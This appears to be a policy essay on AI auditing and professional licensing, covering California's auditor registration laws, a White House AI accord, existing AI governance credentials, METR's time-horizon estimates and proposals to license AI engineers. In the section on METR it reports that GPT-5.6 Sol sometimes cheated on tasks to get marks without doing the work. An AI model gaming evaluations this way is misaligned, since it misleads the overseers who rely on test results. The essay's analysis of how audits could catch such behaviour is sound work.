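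### California registers auditors

In September California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing, CIO Dive reported. Under the first, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must register with the state's Government Operations Agency from 2029 before they offer, sell or conduct an audit of the AI controls that a company needs to comply with state law. Registration is therefore a licence, but applicants don't have to demonstrate any knowledge to get it.

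The auditor must send the agency a description of her services, a list of any certifications she holds, and her standard audit procedure. The procedure must name the standards she applies and give the basis for any claim that her methods are accurate, reliable or valid. An auditor could truthfully answer that she has no basis for such a claim and makes none. She must follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", so the statute allows for the possibility that there are none.

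An audit team must collectively have the knowledge and skill to audit competently, but the law doesn't list what its members must know. Licensed accountants count as meeting this requirement if they follow their own profession's standards, which also require competence. The accountants' exam is therefore the only one that gives an applicant a legal advantage. The agency may adopt further standards of competence, so it could later add an exam by regulation.

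The rules on conflicts of interest are again much firmer. An auditor may not assess controls that she designed, and nobody may help audit a company where they had material responsibility for the same subject in the previous twelve months. The agency can strike off an auditor who breaks the rules.

The second law, as reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), concerns "independent verification organisations", auditors whom the state designates as experts in assessing the risks of AI. The agency has until 2028 to write the criteria for choosing them. An earlier draft would have had a state commission develop standards for assessing AI models. Under the law as passed, each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the agency decides whether the applicant is competent. The agency must also consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.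 Developers do not have to hire these organisations.

The legislature also changed how much protection an assessment gives a developer. One early version made certification a defence against a claim for injury, and a later one required courts to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. In the final version, the fact that an audit took place is relevant to a lawsuit but does not settle it. That seems wise while nobody knows how often the assessors are right.

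Opponents of the register made much the same complaint as ACM had made about software licences. Citizen Portal reported that Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because the field had no objective standards for judging an auditor's quality. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition replied that business would not work without audited accounts and that registered auditors could give the public similar confidence in AI. His comparison depends on AI auditors having something like the accountants' agreed rules, which Bennett said they lack. However, the Chamber's members include companies that might prefer not to be audited.

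### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026) and fits on one page (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). Each company promises internal controls, a team to check them, an outside assessment and a board committee to receive the reports.

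The accord requires an outside "auditor or evaluator", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), to assess whether the controls work as intended. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the accord names no common auditor or single method of testing. Instead, the companies will meet to set standards, so they will have a large part in deciding what counts as a good assessment of their own controls.

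Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) observes that two companies could keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors and outside review of their work. Schellman would presumably meet any such minimum, but the accord does leave the gap she describes. She also mentions a joint offering from the American accountants' institute and the company AIUC, which tries to put both of the auditor's jobs into one product by combining an accountant's examination of a firm's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents.

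By November the more immediate worry was finding qualified auditors. Irwin (2026) reported in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* that too few people had the skills to staff a strong system, such as one proposed in Massachusetts that would let assessors see models before release and question the companies. Training more may take longer than many legislators realise. A federal task force announced in October was due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about early February 2027.

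### What existing credentials cover

Two professional associations already certify knowledge of AI governance by exam. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) has offered a certificate in AI governance, with a published body of knowledge, since 2024. ISACA, an association of information-systems auditors, added a credential in AI audit in 2025 for people who already hold a qualification such as the American accountants' licence. Both are certifications rather than licences, because no law bars people without them from the work.

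ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, is a standard for the firms that certify companies' AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. It covers the competence of the firms' auditors but prescribes no exam. Each firm has to set its own criteria and evaluate its staff, whether by interviewing them, watching them work or testing them.

The table uses the subject outlines that the IAPP and ISACA published for their exams in 2025.

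| Credential or standard | Law | Management process | Technical testing of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAPP certificate (100 multiple-choice questions, 85 of them scored) | 19 to 23 scored questions, which also cover standards and frameworks | Most of the rest | No section of its own; parts of the sections on developing and deploying AI |
| ISACA credential (90 multiple-choice questions) | Part of one topic out of five in a section worth 33% | Most of the exam, including how to plan an audit and collect evidence | One topic out of seven in a section worth 46% |
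| ISO/IEC 42006 (no set exam) | Auditors need to know the legal requirements that bear on the client's system | Nearly all of it | Auditors need to understand AI well enough to judge the client's controls, but they certify the management system and not the model |

If ISACA's topics count equally within each section, about six of the exam's 90 questions cover techniques for testing AI. Other questions cover subjects useful in that work, such as data and attacks on AI systems. But a candidate could get all six testing questions wrong and still pass comfortably.

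This makes sense for the jobs these credentials serve. A bank that buys a model to sort loan applications needs somebody who knows who approved the purchase, which laws apply and what happens when a customer complains. She can learn that from a book and answer questions on it that independent markers would grade alike. Her correct answers are poor evidence that she could find a hidden objective in a frontier model, or tell whether a developer's own testers had tried hard enough. Nobody seems to have compared the audits of people who hold either credential with those of people who hold neither.

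### The British plan for a profession

The British government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* of September 2025 considered how to vouch for people who work in AI "assurance", its word for measuring and checking AI systems and reporting the result. The options included certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the procedures they use and accrediting their firms. The government thought professional certification was the most promising place to start, but that the field was not ready for it. It planned to convene a group of interested organisations to prepare for certification, starting with a voluntary code of ethics and then a framework of skills. It also set aside £11 million for new methods of assurance.

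Wilensky found that occupations usually wrote their formal codes of ethics last, after they had won legal protection. The British plan puts the code near the beginning, which is sensible in a young field because people can agree that an auditor should disclose who pays her long before they agree on how to test a model. The American laws follow a similar pattern, with exact rules on conflicts of interest and vague ones on what auditors must know. But a code will not make an honest auditor better at finding dangerous behaviour, so the skills framework will have to describe what she should be able to do.

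### One model and three results

An exam on testing AI models needs questions that competent testers would answer the same way. Many already exist, such as how much a series of tests that found no problems proves, whether the test questions had leaked into the training data, or how a grader's mistakes affect a score. Such questions are harder to find when a test's result depends on a choice that experts have not agreed how to make.

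METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated by getting the marks without doing the work as intended, so METR had to decide how to score those attempts.

A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks that take a person twenty hours, completing 40 honestly, failing 40 and cheating on 20. Counting cheating as failure gives a success rate of 40 per cent and a horizon shorter than twenty hours. Counting it as success gives 60 per cent and a horizon longer than twenty hours. Excluding the cheating attempts leaves 40 successes in 80, and a horizon of exactly twenty hours. Three evaluators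 could therefore report different horizons from the same records without making an arithmetic error.

METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. An intermediate treatment gave 71 hours. METR considered none of the three estimates robust, and had warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

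Each way of scoring cheating has merits. A customer who wants to hand over a long job should count it as failure, because she will not get the job done. Someone worried about danger may hesitate to do so, because the model might have managed the task if it had not found a shortcut. Leaving out the attempts in which the model cheated biases the result if it cheats mostly on tasks it cannot do. An examiner could fairly ask a candidate to explain all this, but not to give the model's time horizon, even though a company's framework might set a limit on that number.

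In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real programming problems that uses software tests to decide whether a model has solved each one. OpenAI examined the 138 problems (27.6 per cent) that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. The share among the other 362 is unknown but probably lower, because OpenAI selected problems on which models did badly. The 59.4 per cent figure applies only to the audited problems, so it does not show that most of the benchmark is faulty.

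If the 82 tests reject every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score about 84 per cent. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which can raise scores. The name included "Verified" because OpenAI had paid software developers to screen the problems in 2024. The developers were qualified and looked specifically for unfair tests, but they missed many.

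Programming is one of the easier abilities to test, since a program either runs correctly or it doesn't, but there is no such check on whether a model would deceive its developer. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, AI systems are also evolving faster than the methods auditors use to evaluate them. An exam could reasonably test whether an auditor can find an evaluation's assumptions and say what the result would be under different ones, but it could not yet certify that she knows the right way to evaluate a frontier model.

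### Whether the audits will create the knowledge

Supporters of the new laws can accept all of this and still argue that the knowledge will develop once companies have to pay for it. The Malackowskis cite Underwriters Laboratories, which an insurance investigator founded in Chicago in 1894 to test electrical products. They also cite the American securities laws of 1933 and 1934, which they credit with building a profession of company auditors.

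The securities laws are a weak precedent, because Congress gave work to an occupation that had already had exams for decades. New York passed a law on certified public accountants in 1896 and set an exam the same year. British company law fits the argument better, because the duty to appoint auditors came about a century before the required qualification. Parliament imposed the duty on companies in 1844, and the auditors could be shareholders with no training in accounts. It dropped the duty in 1856 and restored it in 1900. The chartered accountants of England and Wales formed their institute in 1880, but the law did not generally require a company's auditor to belong to a recognised accountancy body until 1948.

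Underwriters Laboratories had two advantages that AI auditors lack. Its engineers could overheat a wire and see whether it caught fire, and the insurers who supported them lost money if a bad product passed. Developers pay their own AI auditors, and a flaw an auditor misses may not appear for years, and may then be mistaken for a flaw in the next model.

Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, gave the classic version of the opposing argument in *The Audit Society* (1997), which holds that auditors who cannot easily inspect the quality of the work tend to inspect the organisation's system for controlling it. Organisations then arrange their work to leave the right records. Under the Illinois act, one firm might spend three weeks reading a developer's files while another spent three months trying to break its safeguards. Both could sign a report that the developer had substantially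 complied, and the first firm's audit would cost less and upset fewer people.

New York City has enforced a third-party audit requirement for AI since July 2023, although DLA Piper called the Illinois act the only American AI law with one. The city's requirement applies to employers who use automated tools to choose job applicants. The auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects people from each sex and ethnic group, then divides it by the rate for the group with the highest. If a tool selects 30 per cent of men and 24 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. Any two auditors with the same data should get the same answer, so one could certainly write an exam on the calculation. But it does not measure whether the tool picks good workers, and the city set no ratio that a tool must reach.

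In *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. Employers had considerable freedom to decide whether the law covered their tools, so the low number does not prove that most of them broke it. It does suggest that requiring audits can create little demand for them, even when the audit is only a simple calculation.

The Illinois duty should create demand for audits more reliably, since it covers a few very large companies that cannot easily deny having trained a frontier model. Within a few years it will probably also settle a fair number of procedural questions, such as which records a developer should keep and how an auditor should handle disagreement. It is less likely to produce knowledge of how to test models. Auditors in California may redact trade secrets from their published procedures, and developers in Illinois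 may redact the audit reports. A firm that discovers a better test has a commercial reason to keep it private, whereas medical researchers published their trials, which allowed other doctors to criticise them.

Illinois could use the reports it collects under its act to judge auditors, though the act does not mention this use. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 72 hours, and must also send it each redacted audit report. An official could check whether the last audit before each incident had noticed the weakness. But if there were ten developers and one incident a year among them, five years would produce only five cases, divided among several audit firms, which is too few to rank them. The state would learn faster by asking auditors to examine models with planted faults, as Marks and his colleagues did, and it could publish how many faults each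 firm found.

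## The proposal to license AI engineers

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), the American law professor Chinmayi Sharma proposes licensing the engineers who build AI models, whereas Illinois and California chose to regulate the people who check them. ACM called licences for software engineers premature because the field knew too little, and some lawyers say the same about AI. Sharma replies that the field's immaturity is the reason to license, since licensing would work by "harnessing latent expertise and good intentions to force the discipline to mature".

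Sharma opens with the rush in 2020 to build AI tools that could diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course. She cites a review of 62 such models that found none fit for clinical use. Many of the faults were elementary. Some developers used scans of children as their examples of lungs without the disease, so their models learned to tell children from adults. Any competent examiner could write a question about that mistake, so it is good evidence for testing people on the settled parts of machine learning. It is weaker evidence for her proposed licence, because the 62 models came from research papers and she would exempt research that isn't sold to the public.

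### Who would need a licence, and what they would have to know

Under Sharma's plan, people would need a licence to build commercial AI products. Training a model would count as AI engineering, and configuring one probably would too. A licensing board would decide whether collecting the data and testing the result also count. The board could also create several grades of licence, much as nurse practitioners now do some work that only doctors used to do.

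Under Sharma's proposal, candidates would take an accredited degree. Leading universities already teach many of the same AI courses, but few make safety, security or ethics compulsory, and Sharma thinks they should. Candidates would then have to demonstrate their competence. She does not say what an exam would cover or how to choose its questions, and leaves all of that work to the board. The committee behind the abandoned software exam listed 138 activities before it wrote any questions.

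The board would be federal, because AI products cross state lines, and would include members of the public. She cites precedents that include the federal licences for pilots and reactor operators. The board and professional associations would write detailed technical and ethical standards together, and the board could suspend or expel engineers who ignored them.

She offers the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* as a model for those standards. Thousands of experts spent six years reviewing research, testing drafts in the field and answering public comments. But the field tests found weak agreement among clinicians diagnosing major depression, so even a carefully developed and widely used manual can leave them disagreeing about a patient. The manual is also a poor example of what licensing boards do. Its checklists date from 1980, some eighty years after every state had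 licensed doctors, and grew largely out of the work of researchers who needed to be sure they were studying the same disorder.

### The charge of restricting competition

Sharma concedes that American cosmetologists need, on average, ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians, and she finds the case for licensing hair braiders dubious at best. But she argues that a few absurd licences are no reason to reject the rest, and that even harsh critics of licensing accept it where customers cannot judge the work.

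She also studies mistakes in how medicine was regulated. Doctors let legislatures write standards of care into statutes, where the standards went out of date. Underfunded boards disciplined too few bad doctors, and boards full of practitioners kept competitors out. She therefore proposes that Congress leave the standards to the profession, fund the board properly and open its disciplinary work to the public. The board would have as many non-practising engineers as practising ones, and a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission could enforce the rules.

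She also relies on antitrust law as a safeguard. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled against North Carolina's dental board, which was controlled by practising dentists and had told non-dentists to stop offering teeth whitening. But that was a state board, and federal antitrust law generally does not apply to federal agencies, so the national board she wants might be exempt.

The board's membership is a further problem, because most people with recent experience of building the largest models work for a handful of companies. If they persuaded the board to require a test that costs five million dollars, their employers could easily afford it, but a start-up might have to close. Sharma herself makes this argument against regulating AI companies directly, and it applies to her board as well. She expects licences to help start-ups, since an engineer who left a large company could show hers to investors.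 That seems plausible, though an engineer who has worked for a famous company may not need a licence to attract them.

### A profession because nobody is sure

Bryan Choi, another American law professor, begins his argument with negligence lawsuits. In an ordinary case, a jury asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and it may decide that a whole industry was careless. In 1932, for example, an American appeals court held the owner of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios then, but the court said they should have.

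Courts usually judge doctors and lawyers by a different standard, customary care. Choi (2024) explains in *AI Malpractice* that under this standard the jury may ask only whether the defendant departed from the field's accepted practice. Other practitioners normally have to testify about what that practice is. The practice of a minority school counts too, even if most of the field thinks it wrong. A 1906 legal textbook quoted by Sharma said that courts should judge a physician's treatment by the standards of his own school, so a homeopath who gave the standard homeopathic remedy was fairly safe from liability.

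Choi argues that this standard suits an occupation when its work is an inexact art that depends on judgement, bad outcomes are common even when practitioners do the work well, and society needs the service badly enough to want it anyway.

The test about judgement reverses the usual precondition. Wilensky, Abbott and Larson all thought that an occupation's claim to authority rested on knowledge its members shared, whereas Choi treats the lack of settled knowledge as a reason for courts to defer to practitioners. When engineers agree on the load a beam can bear, a jury can compare the beam with the calculation. But when a patient dies and nobody knows for certain what would have saved him, a jury may blame the surgeon for an outcome that good surgeons cannot always avoid. Choi points out that courts began to defer to doctors when the profession was weak and divided, and that they have withdrawn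 some of that deference from architects and engineers.

This is consistent with the argument that licences require codified knowledge, because the two concern different powers. The customary care standard gives practitioners the right to be judged in court by their peers' practice. It doesn't stop anyone from doing the work, so it needs no exam. Choi accordingly says that licences, degrees and ethical codes are "neither sufficient nor necessary" for it. Sharma thinks courts will refuse the standard to AI engineers until they are licensed. Recent cases about programmers support her, but the history better supports Choi, because courts deferred to doctors before medical licensing and education looked anything like they do today.

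### Strict liability for the time being

In Choi's view, AI easily passes the test about bad outcomes and passes the one about judgement more narrowly, but it had not yet passed the one about social need when he wrote. He compares AI with aviation, which an influential 1938 summary of American law classed as "ultrahazardous" because aircraft were hard to control, could do serious damage and were not yet a common or essential means of transport. Ultrahazardous activities carry strict liability, which means the operator pays for the damage however careful it was. The rule gradually fell out of use for aviation as flying became safer and more common, and Choi expected AI to follow the same course.

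In her Jotwell review of the article, Rebecca Crootof agreed about strict liability in the near term but thought the tests were vague. It is hard to say when uncertainty becomes "substantial" or a service "essential", and a judge who decides too early may set a precedent that later judges find hard to escape. She also suggested using different standards for different decisions. This seems sensible, since software that reads hospital scans serves a more vital need than a chatbot that writes poems.

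Later that year, in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, Choi (2024) moved towards fault as the default rule. Supporters of strict liability often say that it makes companies use what they know about preventing harm. Choi objected that if developers don't know how to prevent harm at a reasonable cost, strict liability only penalises them. He still thought strict liability was the right choice for anyone who believes that AI is not ready for public release.

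### Whether the experts converged

Choi expected experts to agree about AI sooner than they had about ordinary software. A programmer designs every path through a program, while someone training a model picks from a short list of methods that have worked before and fits the model to data. PyTorch, a widely used programming library, offered 21 ready-made formulas for scoring a model's errors, for example. Choi also thought models were easier to test. Ordinary code can fail at any untested branch, but a trained model is a smooth mathematical function, so its results on a sample of cases give some indication of how it will handle similar ones.

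By 2026 developers had largely converged on how to build large models, but much less on how to measure them. METR's estimate of the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR scored the model's cheating, and experts had approved faulty tests for a leading programming benchmark. Choi had already noted in his later essay that NIST, the American standards institute, reported no consensus on reliable ways to measure AI risks.

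His argument from smoothness is also weaker for language models than for the image classifiers he often uses as examples. A smooth function can still be very steep, so a small change in a picture may change the answer completely. Text may not allow a small change at all, since no word lies halfway between "do" and "don't". His forecast looks better for a model that reads X-rays, where doctors can compile an answer key. Two years is a short time to judge the forecast, but a court deciding whether a company took enough care needs agreement on how to test models more than on how to build them.

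### One release under three rules

Suppose a company releases a chatbot that gives advice about food and health. Its engineers tested it on thousands of single questions but not on long conversations. A man tells the chatbot that he takes simvastatin. Forty messages later he asks for a healthy breakfast drink, and it recommends grapefruit juice. He drinks a litre a day, his muscles begin to break down, and he sues.

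Under customary care, the plaintiff has to show that the company did less than developers normally do. If seven out of ten comparable companies test only single questions, the plaintiff probably loses. Expert witnesses need to know what other companies do, but not whether it works. In a review for Jotwell, Crootof similarly points out that OpenAI could argue it did far more than custom required with ChatGPT, because hardly any customs existed for releasing such a model responsibly. The standard therefore protects developers most when the field has the fewest established good practices.

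Under ordinary negligence, the jury can decide that all ten companies should have tested long conversations. One common way to judge this is to compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Suppose the extra tests would have cost a company $400,000, and the court values each serious injury at $1 million. The company was careless to skip the tests if they would have prevented three injuries, a benefit of $3 million, but not if the expected number was 0.2, a benefit of only $200,000. The verdict depends on an estimate that AI researchers may be unable to agree on, so the jury may choose the more persuasive witness.

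Under strict liability, nobody has to estimate the value of the tests in court. The man still has to prove that the advice caused his injury, but a pharmacologist can explain most of that. The company has to make the estimate itself before the release, because it will pay for the injuries either way.

| Rule | What he must prove about the company's care | What experts need to agree on, besides the cause of the injury | Likely result |
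|---|---|---|---|
| Customary care | It did less than developers normally do | What developers normally do | He loses |
| Ordinary negligence | A reasonable company would have tested long conversations | How much harm the tests would have prevented, and their cost | Either side could win |
| Strict liability | Nothing | Nothing further | He wins |

Strict liability thus requires the least knowledge of AI, which is a reason to use it while the field is unsettled. It works less well when it is unclear what caused the harm. If a criminal had used the chatbot to help plan an attack, the court would have to decide whether he could have carried out the attack without it.

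### Whether a licensing board could create knowledge

Sharma claims that licensing would mature the field, but this depends on a board producing agreement that researchers have not reached. She suggests that agreement could come from experts the board gathers to write standards, from engineers sharing information across companies, and from the threat of malpractice suits, which would push engineers to define good practice.

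Convening experts works well when the main benefit comes from everyone doing the same thing. A board could decide within months what counts as an incident, which test records to keep and who must sign them. But a vote can't establish whether a safeguard that works on today's model will work on next year's. American medical boards raised standards by refusing graduates of bad schools, which pushed schools to teach bacteriology, but that knowledge came from laboratories such as Koch's.

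Her phrase "latent expertise" suggests that AI knowledge is in a similar position, with companies keeping what works to themselves. This may be partly true. One company may have learned that a popular safeguard fails in long conversations while its rivals still rely on it, and a professional duty to share such findings could save lives. But OpenAI, which has more inside knowledge than almost anyone, admits that it would struggle to make its safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation. Companies lack the theory they would need for that, so sharing what they know would not be enough.

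The threat of lawsuits may also discourage the sharing. Sharma admires the way airlines and pilots report safety problems, but in the United States the aviation regulator generally does not penalise pilots for unintentional mistakes they report to NASA. An AI engineer who reported a near miss under Sharma's system might be giving evidence to a plaintiff. She would need similar protection, which would weaken the threat that is supposed to make her careful. Malpractice trials do make customs public, as Choi points out, but like a job analysis, they cannot show that the customs work.

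A board could create knowledge by using its powers to run experiments. Suppose engineers disagree about two ways of testing a product before release. The board could assign one method at random to each new product and require reports of serious faults after release. If 10 per cent of products had serious faults with one method and 20 per cent with the other, the board would need about 200 releases with each method to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Developers of ordinary commercial AI might release 400 products in a few months. If the makers of the largest models together released twenty a year, the experiment would take twenty years, and neither method would still be in use by then. Sharma does not propose such experiments, but they would answer her critics better than setting up another committee would.

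### Who decides on a release

An engineer may know that a model needs another month of testing but have no power to delay its release. Sharma expects a licence to give engineers that power. A hospital cannot order a doctor to see twice as many patients if that would mean giving them negligent care, and she thinks an AI engineer could refuse a dangerous order on the same grounds. But many American states also protect doctors by restricting companies from employing them or controlling their medical decisions, and nobody has proposed such a rule for AI companies. Sharma also cites the licensing of reactor operators as a precedent, but they follow procedures that other people wrote.

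Sharma makes a stronger suggestion when she discusses the 1981 collapse of two suspended walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. An engineer had not properly checked a change to the rods that held up the walkways before approving it. The civil engineers' professional society held that whoever seals a design is responsible for all of it. Sharma would apply the same principle to the engineer who gives final approval to an AI product, who would be responsible for everything from its data to its safety tests.

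Requiring a licensed engineer to seal an AI model before release would give a named person the power to block a bad one, as Parnas wanted for software. A competent engineer could have found with simple arithmetic that the design change at the Hyatt doubled the load on a crucial joint, but an engineer sealing an AI model has no equivalent calculation to check. The company could also ask one engineer after another until someone signed. If it had twenty licensed engineers and each had a 90 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would sign would still be 88 per cent. To prevent this, the rule would need to make the first refusal binding until the board had reviewed it.

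NSPE also wants licensing standards for AI, but only for people who design, develop, deploy or oversee systems that directly affect public safety. This would cover fewer products than Sharma's licence but more kinds of people, including some who deploy a model they didn't build. NSPE does not say what exam they would take, and NCEES has not offered a software exam since 2019. NSPE represents licensed engineers, who would gain from such a rule, though limiting it to systems that directly affect public safety makes it easier to justify.

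In *Licensing AI Engineers*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2024) had "mixed feelings" about an earlier draft of Sharma's article. He saw the appeal of licensing but doubted that it was feasible. One of his readers asked how a board could control people who download a model made abroad and run it themselves. Another, Adrian Gropper, objected that the Hippocratic oath was never meant for corporate employees. He suggested licensing the engineers who apply AI for a particular client, much as a doctor chooses among drugs she did not make.

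An engineer who chose a model for a hospital would owe her loyalty to the hospital and its patients, and could reject a model without its developer's permission. An examiner could give her a description of the wards and a model's test results, and ask whether she would use the model there. She would still have no say over what the developer released to everyone else.
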